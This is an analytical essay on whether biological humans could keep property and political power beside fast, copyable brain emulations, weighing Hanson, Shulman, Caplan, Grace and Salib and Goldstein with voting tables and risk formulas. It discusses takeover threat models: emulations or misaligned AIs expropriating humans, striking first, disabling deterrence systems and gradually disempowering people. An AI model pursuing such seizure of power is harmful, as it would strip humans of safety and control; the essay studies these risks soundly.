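In an interview with Wiblin, the AI researcher David Duvenaud gives a precedent. English aristocrats before the Industrial Revolution owned the land, had the political connections and could see what was happening, yet they mostly missed out on the new wealth. This is a good reason to doubt that owning things at the start guarantees a large share of the wealth later. The aristocrats didn't starve, however, and Hanson likewise expects humans to be rich and comfortable but to have little to do with running the emulations' world.

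### What changes at five times human speed

Hanson's thousandfold speed conflicts with the 2026 hardware estimate, which allows about five times human speed. The difference matters a great deal for politics.

| Calendar time | At 1,000 times human speed | At five times human speed |
|---|---|---|
| A one-day debate | 2.7 subjective years | 5 subjective days |
| One month, in which the economy doubles | 83 subjective years | 5 subjective months |
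| Four years between elections | 4,000 subjective years | 20 subjective years |

If emulations ran at a thousand times human speed, humans could hardly take part in government. By the time Tomas had read a proposed law and thought about it overnight, the emulated officials who wrote it might have changed careers. Hanson thinks the main long-run danger to humans is war or revolution among emulations, because emulations could go through a few millennia of history in a few calendar years. At five times human speed, they would go through only a decade or two in the same period, and Tomas could still deal with emulated officials, though he would find it tiring.

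A thousand copies running at human speed lower wages as much as one copy running a thousand times faster, because they do the same number of hours of work. Monthly doubling could still be possible too, because the factory estimate is based on today's machines. Hanson's suggestion that further innovation might cut the doubling time to a week or a day is harder to believe if the inventors are slower.

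The emulations' high speed would help Tomas as an investor. Savings double in a month, but an emulation running at a thousand times human speed experiences that month as 83 years. Hanson therefore expected slower people to be much more tempted to save, so over time they might come to own more. At five times human speed, an emulation experiences the wait as only five months and has almost as much reason to save as Tomas does.

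### Votes and armies

Copying alone could let emulations far outvote humans, and Hanson expects emulations to weight votes by speed as well. If humans shared an electorate with them under that rule, eight million emulations running at a thousand times human speed would have as many votes as eight billion humans. At five times human speed, 1.6 billion emulations would be needed to match the human vote.

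Humans who were outvoted might still hope that no army would act against them. In 1994 Hanson saw no clear military consequences of emulation apart from the dangers of any sudden change. A soldier with a recent backup needn't fear death, but that only amounts to cheaper labour and doesn't show whether attackers or defenders would have the advantage.

Shulman worries about what happens when some countries allow emulated minds to be copied and others forbid it. Suppose the economy of a country that allows copying doubles every month, while that of a rival that forbids it hardly grows. Even if the first country starts with a hundredth of the rival's output, it overtakes the rival in seven months, and it might soon be strong enough to disarm everyone else. This assumes that it can turn output into weapons before the rival attacks or drops its own ban. Biological humans would also lose a protection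 against their own government. Human soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd that might include their relatives, but a government with emulated soldiers could pick a person who wouldn't refuse and copy him.

Hanson compares the fear that emulations will revolt to a fear that short people will kill all the tall people tonight. Short people don't do this partly because some of their best friends are tall, and partly because another group they belong to, such as blond people, might be attacked next. He adds that violence is more common between groups who live apart, so he advises against banishing emulations to space or the seas. In his own later scenario, though, the two groups do live apart, since emulations live in cities that humans can't comfortably enter and think too fast to converse with them. Slower emulations could still have human friends.

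### Why copies might act as one

Weak people have often gained from rivalry among the strong, because each side wants supporters. A powerful emulation with powerful enemies might offer Tomas something in return for his help. But such offers could stop if emulations form the self-sacrificing groups of copies that Shulman calls superorganisms.

Copies made from a single saved file all start with the same motives, whereas ordinary allies have trouble trusting each other because each can hide its own interests. Shulman suggests that the group could test those motives exhaustively by putting copies through staged situations and inspecting their software, then make every later copy from the file that passed. To keep copies from diverging, each would agree to be deleted after a short time and replaced by a fresh one.

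Some emulations would accept deletion because they saw it as no worse than forgetting an evening. In a 2009 survey that Shulman cites, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned toward the view that a person survives when a machine destroys their body and builds a functionally identical copy elsewhere. Other emulations might consider deletion real death and agree to it anyway, as a soldier might die for a country. Even an emulation that cares only about its own future has a reason to encourage loyalty among its copies. If A is about to split into B and C, and cares equally about both, A will usually do best if B and C also care equally about each other.

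Loyal groups would have an economic advantage. They could try different kinds of training on thousands of copies and keep only the best result. They would also need courts less to stop members from selling valuable copies to rivals. When wages barely cover the cost of hardware, even a modest advantage lets one group outbid the rest for computers.

Superorganisms could make war more tempting. In Shulman's example, a country can destroy its enemy by striking first, but retaliation will kill 90% of its own inhabitants. That would be a disaster for ordinary people, but a superorganism would regard the loss much as it regards everyday deletion, and would rebuild. If the surviving tenth of the economy still doubled monthly, it would return to full size after about 3.3 doublings (log₂10), or in less than four months. Tomas has no backup, so he would have a 90% chance of dying even though his side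 chose the war and won it.

Emulations could also make peace easier. Shulman imagines two distrustful states, each run by copies of a different person, that set up joint inspection teams. The teams can send only short, public messages, and the states regularly reset the inspectors to a saved file, so an inspector can report a violation without carrying home military secrets. States could expand this system into a single world authority, with as many as one inspector for each of the other residents. It could enforce a liberal constitution or a permanent tyranny. Either way, rulers who could trust each other's promises would have little reason to compete for Tomas's support.

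Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that evolution and business have both had plenty of time to produce groups that benefit from shared values, but have done so mainly on small scales. Teams are more loyal than firms, and firms more than nations. A group that kept returning to a single saved mind would innovate less, because the copy that was best on average might be much worse at each job than a specialist. Contracts and property rights would provide most of the same gains more cheaply, since a copy could agree before its creation to end when it could no longer pay for its computer. Hanson concluded that emulations might form somewhat larger loyal groups than people do, but not groups the size of a civilization.

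Hanson is probably right about the economy as a whole, where specialists matter, but his objection is much weaker for police officers and soldiers. A government that wants obedience doesn't need much innovation from its riot squads, and it would gain a lot from knowing that they would all follow the same order. A loyal group too small to run an economy could therefore still hold a country by force.

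### When institutions no longer need people

Humans could also lose power gradually, without a coup or a war. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) discusses a 2025 argument by Kulveit and colleagues about this process, which they called "gradual disempowerment". Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. As AI takes over those roles, the pressure to serve people weakens, even if every law and election remains in place. This can happen without anyone planning it, as each ministry or company replaces staff to save money. Making each AI do what its designers intend wouldn't prevent it, because an obedient AI can work for an institution that has stopped serving the public.

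Emulations could have the same effect even if they all kept their originals' values. Suppose a government is funded by taxes on human workers. If the emulation economy grows to 4,096 times the size of the old one and pays tax at the same rate, humans will provide about 0.02% of the revenue, even if their wages don't fall. Halina Brandt's emulation may be fond of Tomas, but the officials who fund a hospital for biological humans would lose almost nothing if it closed. Humans who owned shares would have some leverage, but less than workers have, because a strike stops production the same day, while an unhappy shareholder can usually only sell to someone else.

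Oil states provide a rough test, because their governments can fund themselves with income that few citizens help to produce. *The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross 2014) compares how often oil producers and other countries became democracies, counting a country as a producer if its oil output is worth at least $100 per person a year. Between 1940 and 1980, the two groups became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, non-producers did so at more than twice the rate of producers, or five times the rate if the threshold is $500.

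The proposed explanation is that foreign companies kept most of the oil profits until the 1970s, when governments nationalized the industry or forced better terms. Rulers could then use the money to cut taxes and buy support. The timing is much better evidence than a simple correlation between oil and dictatorship, because many countries had oil in both periods and the difference appeared only when their governments began to collect the income. Oil prices also soared in the 1970s, so the change in ownership may not explain all of the difference.

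The main challenge comes from Haber and Menaldo, who argue in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) that oil states may differ from others in lasting ways that nobody has measured. Weak institutions, for instance, might lead a country both to rely on oil and to remain a dictatorship. Using data going back to 1800 and methods that allow for permanent differences between countries, they found no general tendency for resources to prevent democracy. They judged that 45 of 53 resource-reliant states had benefited or been unaffected.

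Andersen and Ross reply that a study of those 53 states alone has no control group. The oil states became somewhat more democratic, but other countries became much more so. When they reran the statistical models on the same data and allowed the effect of oil to change around 1980, they found that oil had strongly inhibited democracy since then. Their argument is stronger, but their result covers only about thirty years, and the number of significant producers had reached just 49 by 2006.

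The evidence mostly concerns dictatorships that failed to become democracies. It is a much weaker guide to whether democracies lose their freedoms, and Canada and the United States, both democracies, were among the eleven large producers of 1960 that remained so. So if Tomas still has political rights when emulations arrive, he might keep them for a long time, but he would probably find them very hard to win back if he lost them.

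Emulations could weaken the position of biological humans more than oil wealth would. Even the richest oil state needs human police officers and clerks, but emulations could fill those jobs too. Unlike oil, emulated workers could also strike, vote and rebel, so a government that depended on them would have to bargain with them. Its institutions might remain very responsive to the public as a whole while largely ignoring its biological members.

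*Why do we need social singularity?* identifies another weakness in accounts of gradual disempowerment. They assume that technology keeps advancing without interruption while people lose power, but chip factories and power grids need orderly government. A state that had stopped looking after its people might not be competent enough to keep those factories and grids running.

### One ruler, a few clans or many different minds

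If one emulation held all the power, Tomas would have no allies. He could appeal only to its conscience, which might be enough if it were an emulation of his sister. A single ruler could also prevent wars between emulations and halt the race to make cheaper workers. But everything would depend on that ruler's character. Suppose one in twenty apparently decent people would become ruthless with absolute power. A single ruler would then bring a 5% chance of a disaster with no remedy. With fifty rulers chosen independently, there is a 92% chance that at least one is ruthless, but almost no chance that most of them are. The others could then restrain the ruthless ones, as long as the ruthless ones didn't copy themselves faster.

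If a few clans were in charge, Tomas's position would depend on how evenly matched they were. In a simple model, the side with more than half of the total power, whether money, votes or weapons, wins any dispute. If two clans have 49% and 48%, and biological humans have 3%, any two of the three can win together, so humans have as much influence over the result as either clan. If one clan grows to 51%, humans have no influence. They also have none if three clans hold 40%, 35% and 22%, because adding humans' 3% never turns a losing side into a winning one. Even in the first case, the two big clans could make a deal with each other and ignore everyone else, and Shulman's inspection teams would help them do so.

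A large and varied population of emulations would give humans the most potential allies. Some emulations would have living friends and relatives, and others would be retired. Hanson expects emulations to become less adaptable after a subjective century or two of work, and then to retire at a slower speed, which is cheaper. *Book Review* gives the example of an emulation with $10 in savings earning 1% a year. If running at full speed costs $100 a year, the ten cents of interest pays for a thousandth of full speed indefinitely. Such a retiree lives on investments, reacts slowly and could lose everything in a war between faster minds. Its interests are much like Tomas's, and Hanson calls these retirees humans' natural allies in keeping the emulation world stable.

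Competition could destroy that variety. In 1994 Hanson predicted that the dominant values would soon be those of the few initial uploads most willing to work for the lowest wages, and that lenders would speed this up by looking for people with extreme and pliable values. Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) explores scenarios in which unrestrained evolution keeps producing complex and intelligent forms of organization at the expense of things people value. Shulman adds that groups near bankruptcy would have to adopt any change to their minds that raised output, even if it risked insanity or altered what they cared about.

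A trillion emulations could still offer Tomas very few kinds of ally. In Hanson's economy, they are copies of fewer than a thousand people, whom employers picked for their productivity. If one copy of a person has no interest in him, the other billion copies probably don't either. More variety would require scanning many more people, including some whose labour nobody wanted to buy, and employers would have no reason to pay for those scans.

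## Would shared law and property rights protect biological humans?

Very few of the emulations in Hanson's forecast might care about Tomas. But they would own things, lend money and make deals with one another, so they would need courts and property rights. If the same law covered Tomas's savings, emulations might not take them, to avoid damaging the legal system that protected their own property.

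### Living like retirees

Hanson's argument starts from the premise that when emulations arrive, humans will own everything the emulation economy grows out of, including land, shares, bonds and patents. He expects emulations to fit easily into existing jobs, firms and institutions because they are so much like the people already there. The first emulations would therefore borrow from human lenders, rent computers from companies with human shareholders, and sue one another in courts that humans set up.

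Emulations would have reason to fear one another. An emulation that lends a copy money for hardware needs to know that the copy will repay it, and a small clan needs to know that a bigger one can't take its savings. Hanson argues in *The Age of Em*, in a passage quoted in the economist Bryan Caplan's Econlib review, that if some emulations seized all human property, they would threaten the legal, financial and political systems on which emulations also rely. Today's retirees do no paid work and own a great deal, and younger people could overpower them, yet societies seldom kill them and take their savings. Hanson calls it "a reasonable hope" that humans could live the same way.

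This argument doesn't require emulations to like humans. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson argues that people worry too much about whether powerful strangers share their values. Trade, contracts and treaties have long let people live in peace with foreigners who look, talk and act differently. Each side mainly needs to know what to expect from the other. On this view, a selfish emulation would respect Tomas's right to his flat for much the same reason a selfish bank does.

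Tomas's position would be weaker than a retiree's, though. Workers spare pensioners partly because they expect to retire themselves and partly because some pensioners are their parents. Pensioners also vote. Emulations wouldn't expect to become biological, as Hanson admits, and most would have no close relatives among living humans.

He answers that emulations would expect to become slow retirees themselves, so even working ones would have a selfish reason to oppose any rule that let the fast rob the slow. But a rule against people with biological bodies could never apply to an emulation, retired or not.

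### When robbing humans would pay

Katja Grace, a researcher known for her surveys of AI experts, was at first sceptical of Hanson's argument but partly changed her mind. She wrote that, at first glance, a powerful machine would gain by taking a person's property whenever it was worth more than the cost of stealing it plus the value of what the person would have produced with it. Once machines can do nearly everything better than people, people produce little that is useful to the machines, so theft should soon become profitable.

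Grace notes that this reasoning is about one strong robber and one weak victim. If there are many of each, the robber also has to worry about the other strong people. She describes law as a commitment by a very large group to side with the victim whenever some members try to dominate others. To break it safely, conspirators must win over people who hold most of the society's power before anyone reports them. Everyone they approach risks punishment just for keeping quiet, and every new recruit makes discovery more likely.

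If the looting succeeded, the winners would face a different problem. They would belong to a smaller group, in a society that had just shown how a majority can loot a minority, and many of them could be in the next minority targeted.

A simple calculation shows how strong this second deterrent could be. Suppose humans own a fraction h of all wealth, and emulations would divide it in proportion to what each already has. Robbery then multiplies every emulation's wealth by 1/(1 − h). But the precedent also adds a probability q that the emulation later loses everything in the same way. Leaving aside the cost of the robbery itself, an emulation comes out ahead on average only if

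(1 − q)/(1 − h) > 1, which means q < h

If humans own half of everything, emulations should accept almost a 50% risk of being robbed later themselves in order to rob humans, but if humans own 1%, a 1% risk is enough to deter them. By this measure, humans would be safer as a poor minority than as a rich one. Emulations would be most tempted to rob humans at the start, when humans own nearly everything, though that is also when there are the fewest emulations.

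The deterrent disappears if everyone can see that the robbery will stop with its first victims. Grace therefore warns against any obvious line at which the law might stop applying. Emulations would hardly need to conspire if there were such a line, because each could guess which side the others would take. The robbery would also look like a special case rather than a precedent. The line between people who have bodies and people who run on chips is about as obvious as any could be. If a rule that only emulations may own property carried a q of just 0.1%, emulations would gain by adopting it even after humans' share of wealth had shrunk to 0.4%.

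Emulations could also do this without breaking any statute, by voting for a tax on biological humans alone. Grace would still count that as a breach of law, because she uses "law" to mean whatever stops people from dominating one another. She argues that a majority would be reluctant to vote for such a tax, not that a court would strike it down.

Guive Assadi reaches a similar condition for trained AI in *The case for AI property rights*. He told the podcaster Daniel Filan in *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026) that AIs that own property would be reluctant to make property in general less secure, including by stealing everything humans have. But the argument works only if the AIs would lose more than they gained by switching to some other rule. One alternative he considers is property rights only for those with a superhuman ability to coordinate. That rule would cover clans of loyal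 copies and exclude Tomas, even though biology isn't one of its criteria.

*Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, a more sceptical essay on the website If Anyone Builds It, describes a city whose laws give mice most of the property and all the big decisions. The mice choose between options by running across a board, and the human residents must obey. Nobody could predict when the humans would revolt, but they would surely end up with the power. They could also ignore the mice's property rights without putting their own at risk, because no human fears being reclassified as a mouse.

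Tomas can sign contracts, hire a lawyer and complain to his sister's emulation, so his position is closer to a pensioner's than a mouse's. How long that stays true depends largely on speed.

### Would both groups use the same courts?

In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson recommends that humans and robots live among one another and use the same or similar institutions to settle disputes, both within each group and between the two. He says these institutions should make as few formal distinctions between the groups as possible.

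Sharing courts would be very difficult if emulations ran a thousand times faster than humans. Suppose an emulation claims to own Tomas's flat, and he has 30 days to respond. If the court counts the emulation's subjective days, his time runs out in 43 minutes. If it counts calendar days, the emulation waits 82 subjective years for his answer. Emulations would probably set up fast courts and leave the slow ones to humans, which would create the clean division that Grace warns about. At five times human speed, 30 subjective days last six calendar days, so one court could serve both groups if each side compromised a little.

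Emulations might not need courts much if reputation could keep them honest. In the interview *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, Filan suggests that reputation could support a good deal of trade between humans and AIs without formal contracts, because word gets around about people who cheat. Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, replies that systems built on reputation alone tend to be small, close communities whose members deal with one another repeatedly, and that complex economies of strangers need more than reputation.

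But Hanson's emulation economy might be such a community. Copies of fewer than a thousand people do most of its work, so the clans could keep track of one another about as easily as villagers can. Hanson suggests that clans might govern themselves and negotiate with one another over rules for their disputes. Humans would have no obvious place in those negotiations. The clans could let the old courts decay without risking their own property, and the first premise of the retiree argument would no longer hold.

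In Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?*, Seth Baum calls Hanson too optimistic and predicts that such clever uploads would figure out how to take all the humans' income. Baum doesn't explain how, but the uploads could do much of this legally. A company run by fast emulations could write contracts that no human had time to read, or issue new shares to insiders until the human shareholders owned almost nothing. Today's investors face these tricks too, and depend on regulators who can keep up with the people they regulate. Tomas would need emulated regulators, or at least emulated lawyers, and would have to trust them.

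### A small risk, repeated very often

Caplan's objection in his Econlib review is that even a small risk of expropriation adds up when history runs a thousand times faster. If each generation of emulations has a probability r of expropriating humans, the chance that it happens within n generations is

P = 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

Caplan supposes that r is 0.5% per generation. If a generation lasts 25 subjective years, emulations running at a thousand times human speed go through 40 generations in a calendar year. The risk is then 18% a year and 87% over a decade. Caplan's figure is "around 40%" a year, which would take about 100 generations, so he must have assumed shorter generations or faster emulations. At five times human speed, a calendar year contains a fifth of a generation, and the risk falls to 0.1% a year.

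The 0.5% is invented, but even a much lower risk would leave Tomas unsafe beside very fast emulations. To have a 90% chance of keeping his property for another 40 calendar years, he would need the risk to be below one in 15,000 per generation. Emulations would have to expropriate humans less than once every 380,000 subjective years on average, which is longer than *Homo sapiens* has existed.

The formula also assumes that the risk stays constant and that each generation decides independently of the last, but neither assumption is likely to hold. If emulations' careers last a subjective century or two, new cohorts would take over less often than every 25 years. The danger may also depend more on economic upheaval than on the passage of time. Hanson expects emulations to find their world more stable than people find theirs today, since even an economy that doubled every month would seem to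 change slowly to minds that fast.

Independence matters even more over long periods. Some legal systems may be stable and others not, and nobody can tell in advance which kind the emulations will have. Suppose the risk per generation is equally likely to be 1% or zero. The average is still 0.5% at the start, but each generation without a robbery makes it more likely that the system is stable, and the total risk can never exceed 50%. The table shows how much these assumptions matter.

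| Assumption | Risk in one calendar year | Risk in ten calendar years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% per 25-year generation, 1,000 times human speed | 18% | 87% |
| 0.5% per 25-year generation, five times human speed | 0.1% | 1% |
| 0.5% per 150-year career, 1,000 times human speed | 3% | 28% |
| 0.5% per 25 years' worth of today's economic growth, economy doubling monthly | 4% | 30% |
| Either 1% or zero per 25-year generation, 1,000 times human speed | 17% | 49% |

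The risk could also grow over time, because each generation of emulations would be further removed from anyone who had known a human, although a long habit of leaving humans alone should make emulations less likely to consider robbing them. Caplan's objection is still serious for very fast emulations, because the risk is about 30% in ten years even under the more favourable assumptions. The objection is weak for emulations running at five times human speed.

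Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em* that Caplan had mistaken a reasonable hope for a guarantee. He expects the age of emulations to last only a year or two of calendar time, and says he can predict little about what would come afterwards. That short span limits the damage to his argument, though 18% a year still comes to 33% over two years. It also offers little reassurance to Tomas, who would like to live for decades. In a rejoinder that shares the book's title, *The Age of Em*, Caplan said he wasn't asking for guarantees. He wanted to know whether his argument was wrong and why, which Hanson's reply hadn't said.

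Caplan himself doesn't expect the robbery. He thinks employers would copy humble, uncomplaining workaholics, who would pose no serious threat to anyone, and he finds the idea of an economy that doubles every month absurd. But docility would only shift the danger to the employers. A docile emulation might never think of robbing Tomas, but it might do so promptly if its employer ordered it to.

### When trade keeps the peace

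Tomas would be safer if emulations also lost something valuable by getting rid of him. Salib and Goldstein (2026) use game theory in *AI Rights for Human Safety* to work out when two sides that could destroy each other would prefer to trade. They wrote about trained AIs whose goals differ from people's, but it seems fair to infer that their model also applies to emulations, because it depends on what each side can gain or lose, not on how its minds were made.

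Under present law, AI systems are the property of whoever makes them. If courts treated Halina Brandt's emulation the same way, its owner could alter or delete it at will, and the police would help the owner if the emulation resisted. An emulation that knew this would have a reason to attack first, and humans who knew that would have a reason to attack before it did. Salib and Goldstein illustrate this situation with hypothetical payoffs, shown here with emulations in place of their AIs.

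| | Humans attack | Humans leave emulations alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Emulations attack** | 1,000 each | Emulations 5,000, humans 0 |
| **Emulations leave humans alone** | Emulations 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

The payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma. Emulations score higher by attacking, whatever humans do. They get 1,000 instead of 0 if humans attack, and 5,000 instead of 3,000 if humans don't. The same is true for humans, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although they would each get 3,000 if neither attacked.

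A treaty wouldn't solve the problem, since a successful attack would leave no court to enforce it. Merely forbidding humans to delete AIs would also be unreliable. Humans would still make the AIs work for them but treat them somewhat better. The AIs would accept this only if it gave them more than the 1,000 they could get by fighting, while humans would insist on more than the 3,000 they could get by leaving the AIs alone. Both can get what they want if there is 5,000 to divide, but not if there is only 3,999. Humans would also be tempted to repeal the rule as soon as it became burdensome.

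Salib and Goldstein propose to let AIs own property, make contracts and sue people who harm them. An AI could then buy computing time from humans and pay for it by, say, designing a vaccine. If either side cheated, a court could make it pay. In their model, each deal earns both sides 3 points. They can make another deal afterwards, but a war ends the game. After 1,667 deals, each side has 5,001 points, more than it could have won by a surprise attack.

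Peace still isn't certain, because a side that expects an attack does best to attack first. Each side has to believe that the other will go on trading. Salib and Goldstein therefore want humans to grant these rights early, while AIs are still weak and humans have to give something up to do it. For emulations, that would mean giving Brandt's emulation a bank account and access to the courts before it could demand them.

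The model also gives a deal in the distant future as much weight as a deal today. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting the future would, in general, simply mean that more deals were needed, but heavy enough discounting would defeat the argument altogether. If there is a probability s that trade breaks down after any given deal, the expected total from trading is

3 + 3(1 − s) + 3(1 − s)² + … = 3/s

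When s is 0.1%, trade brings a total of 3,000, less than the 5,000 from a surprise attack. Trade is worth more only if s is below 0.06%. At one deal a day, the two sides would have to expect more than four and a half calendar years of trade. For an emulation running at five times human speed, that is about 23 subjective years, which is long but imaginable to plan for. At a thousand times human speed, it is over 4,500. The payoffs are invented, so these thresholds aren't forecasts, but they show why very fast emulations might find trade with humans too slow to be worth waiting for.

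### When humans have nothing left to sell

At first humans could sell or rent out what they own. Once emulations had bought the resources they wanted, further trade would depend mostly on human labour. Salib and Goldstein argue that, because of comparative advantage, AIs could keep hiring people even after AIs can do every job better. In their example, a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, while an accountant would need an hour and charge $300. The lawyer still gains by hiring the accountant, since she could earn $500 in that half-hour. Similarly, an AI short of computer chips might pay people to maintain its servers so that it can use its chips for more valuable work.

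This argument fails if humans also need the scarce resource. An AI short of energy would do better, in Salib and Goldstein's words, to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". Emulations, which would need vast amounts of electricity, might run short of resources that humans also need or of ones they don't.

Comparative advantage also guarantees only that some trade is worthwhile, not that it pays enough to live on. Hanson gives the example of horses in *Seek Peace, Not Values*. After cars replaced them, most horses could no longer earn their keep, though they could pull a cart as well as ever. Humans would have one advantage that horses lacked, because emulations would inherit human tastes. Some might pay extra for a biological human's cooking or company.

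Salib and Goldstein limit their claims to AIs of moderate power, which could threaten humanity but would risk serious losses in a war. In one of their examples, a war would destroy 20% of resources, and each side would have an even chance of winning the rest. Each side would get 40% on average by fighting, so both would do better with any peaceful split that gives each more than 40%.

If emulations in this example were certain to win, they would expect 80% from fighting, so they would still do better by letting humans keep anything less than 20%. Humans who were sure to lose could hope to keep at most the share of resources that the war would destroy. If emulations could win while destroying only 0.1% of everything, humans could bargain for no more than that. In a rich enough economy, 0.1% might still keep them in comfort, but they would hold it only as long as they could do that much damage.

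Salib and Goldstein suggest deterring war with a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if AIs ever attacked. If this system were used against emulations, it would threaten the hardware that keeps them alive, so even peaceful emulations would have a strong reason to disable it.

Salib and Goldstein would also deny AIs the right to copy or improve themselves without oversight, because a fast-growing population of copies could soon become too strong for trade to restrain. Emulations would have good reason to trade with humans if there were a few dozen of them, but might have none if there were a trillion. Hanson's economy depends on copying, so a government would have to give up much of that economy's growth to meet the conditions of Salib and Goldstein's model.

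### Merchants in India and Portugal

History offers some evidence about whether law and commerce protect weaker groups. Salib and Goldstein cite research by Saumitra Jha, who found less religious conflict today in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a long history of trading with each other. Peaceful cities may have attracted more trade in the first place. But when Jha and Moses Shayo gave randomly chosen Israelis the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks, these people became more likely to vote for peace.

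The experiment gives some support to the retiree argument, because owning some shares was enough to change how people voted. But it concerned people's own investments, so emulations would protect human shareholders for the same reason only if both groups had money in the same companies.

Portugal's merchants fared much worse. The historian Pieter Emmer, whom Salib and Goldstein quote, says that Portugal "deliberately" harmed itself through the Inquisition. The Inquisition went after rich merchants among the New Christians, the families of Jews who had converted, because it suspected them of still practising Judaism in secret. It took everything its victims owned and used the money to find more victims. Creditors couldn't recover their loans to imprisoned merchants, so foreigners became reluctant to do business with any Portuguese merchant.

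Much as Hanson's argument predicts, robbing one group made credit and contracts less secure for everyone. But this did not stop the Inquisition, which kept the money while merchants, lenders and the wider economy bore the losses. According to Emmer, the king and the nobility could do little about it, because the Inquisition was largely autonomous and the church controlled about a third of the economy.

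In an Indian trading city, by contrast, people who attacked members of the other faith would often have been attacking their own customers and suppliers. This is probably part of why trade protected people there but not in Portugal. The Portuguese merchants were useful to the country, but the people who decided to rob them didn't depend on their business.

Blurring the line between groups didn't help the Portuguese merchants either. Nobody could see who held a secret faith, so many more people had reason to fear arrest than the Inquisition ever charged. Grace's argument suggests such widespread fear should unite people against the robbers, but the people who felt it in Portugal weren't strong enough to act on it.

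A ruler who thinks ahead also has a reason to tax a merchant lightly, because a merchant who survives will do future business that nobody can seize in advance. Salib and Goldstein note that few governments tax foreign companies or immigrants so heavily that their property rights become worthless, even though many of them cannot vote. Doing so would eliminate the benefits of trade. A retired human, by contrast, has savings but little future work to withhold, and may have nowhere else to go.

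Tomas's safety would therefore depend on who could rob him. A clan whose retirees kept their savings in the same funds as Tomas would have good reason to leave those funds alone. But an emulated police force that could keep whatever it confiscated from humans would not have that reason, and the other emulations might be unable to stop it even if the confiscations would hurt them all.

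## What political rules could divide power between humans and emulations?

Tomas would be safer from an emulated police force if his vote helped decide who commanded it. How much his vote matters depends on how the law counts copies. Suppose he lives in a town with 1,000 biological voters. Ten other residents, including his sister Halina, died and became emulations, and each now runs as 1,000 copies. The table shows who wins if humans and emulations each vote as a bloc.

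| Rule | Human votes | Emulation votes | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote per mind | 1,000 | 10,000 | Emulations |
| One vote per original, shared among copies | 1,000 | 10 | Humans |
| Votes weighted by speed, emulations at five times human speed | 1,000 | 50,000 | Emulations |
| Votes weighted by speed, emulations at 1,000 times human speed | 1,000 | 10,000,000 | Emulations |

### One vote per mind

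If the law treated every emulation as a citizen, each copy could vote under ordinary electoral rules. This would protect copies from laws made without them, and electoral offices could run elections much as they do now. But it would also give power to whoever makes the most copies. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) conclude that once people can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, a society must either change one-person-one-vote or regulate the creation of such minds.

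Votes could become very cheap if every copy of an emulation could vote. If a new copy needs six minutes to read and mark a ballot, and running it costs $40,000 an hour, each vote costs $4,000. At $2.28 an hour, the price at which an emulation costs as much to support as Tomas, each vote costs 23 cents, and outvoting eight billion people costs less than $2 billion. The owner could delete the copies the next morning. A law could require each copy to live for a subjective year before voting, which would raise the price of a vote to $20,000 at the lower rate, but a copy that worked during that year could earn the money back.

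### One vote per original

In *3. Uploading*, Dearnaley proposes allocating votes by the biological person who was scanned, so that making more copies doesn't add votes. Halina's emulation inherits her vote and shares it with all later copies, so each of her thousand copies has a thousandth of a vote.

Shulman and Bostrom suggest a similar rule and a way to test whether it is fair. If humans could duplicate themselves, they would probably change their constitutions to stop people from winning elections by creating large numbers of voting clones. A rule that people would accept for themselves in that situation doesn't discriminate against emulations for being software.

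Recent philosophy supports treating copies differently from humans without denying that they are persons. *Artificial Persons* (Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, 2026) argues that an AI could be a person if it had a sense of justice and its own conception of a good life, whether or not it felt anything. But it rejects simply extending human rights to such an AI, partly because the AI could split into any number of duplicates and merge them again. The paper is about designed AI, but a faithful emulation of Halina would have both capacities and could also be split. On this view, she has a strong claim to a political voice, but copying herself a thousand times would give her only a weak claim to a thousand votes.

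To enforce the rule, an electoral office would need a reliable record of which original each emulation came from. An operator might edit a copy and register it as a new person. After a subjective century apart, two honest copies of Halina might also have a fair case for separate votes. *Comment on "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society"* criticizes Bostrom and Shulman's list as too conservative and too anthropomorphic. That criticism applies less to emulations than to other AI, since emulations start out as particular people, but it applies more as they split, merge and change.

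If a person survived being scanned, Dearnaley would make her share one vote with her copies. He leaves open how to divide it. If the shares were equal, a woman with a thousand copies would have less than a thousandth of a vote, and the copies could cast the rest against her.

The human majority would also shrink over time even if nobody cheated. Suppose the town's human population stays at 1,000, people live for 80 years, and everyone becomes an emulation at death. About 12.5 new emulated voters would join the register each year and none would leave, so emulated originals would equal living humans in number after about 79 years. Limiting the vote to a fixed number of years after the scan would prevent this, but emulations would have an obvious reason to oppose the limit.

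The rule would create a much more urgent problem in an economy like Hanson's, where a trillion emulations would do nearly all the work but share fewer than a thousand votes. In a reply to a commenter, Dearnaley argues that an advanced society has to be egalitarian, because even a few angry people with technical skills could do enormous damage. By that argument, his own voting rule looks dangerous. The commenter wondered whether the authorities could power down troublemaking uploads or copy them less often. They could, as long as the people running the uploads' hardware remained loyal to the human voters.

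### Votes weighted by speed

Hanson expects votes to be weighted by speed, so faster emulations would get more votes. Nobody would gain votes by splitting a fast mind into slow ones, and votes would be roughly proportional to spending on hardware, much as shareholders' votes are proportional to their shares. Officials would have to meter every computer to stop owners from speeding up their emulations for registration day and slowing them down afterwards.

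The rule doesn't help Tomas, who can't buy a faster brain. It also hurts his most likely allies, the retired emulations that run slowly to save money, since one running at a thousandth of human speed would have a thousandth of a vote. Adding Dearnaley's rule wouldn't protect the humans either. With one vote each, multiplied by a speed of 1,000, the ten originals would have 10,000 votes to the humans' 1,000.

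### A human veto

A constitution could let everyone vote on ordinary laws but require a separate majority of biological humans to amend it. In the town, 501 humans could then block an amendment that all 10,000 emulations wanted. Emulations would keep a real say in daily government, so they would have less reason to revolt than under Dearnaley's rule.

Emulations might staff the courts that enforce the veto. Judges could reinterpret a clause that the majority could not amend, and legislators could pass an ordinary tax that took all the money in Tomas's bank account without changing his constitutional rights. The veto therefore protects him only if the constitution also limits what legislators can take through ordinary laws.

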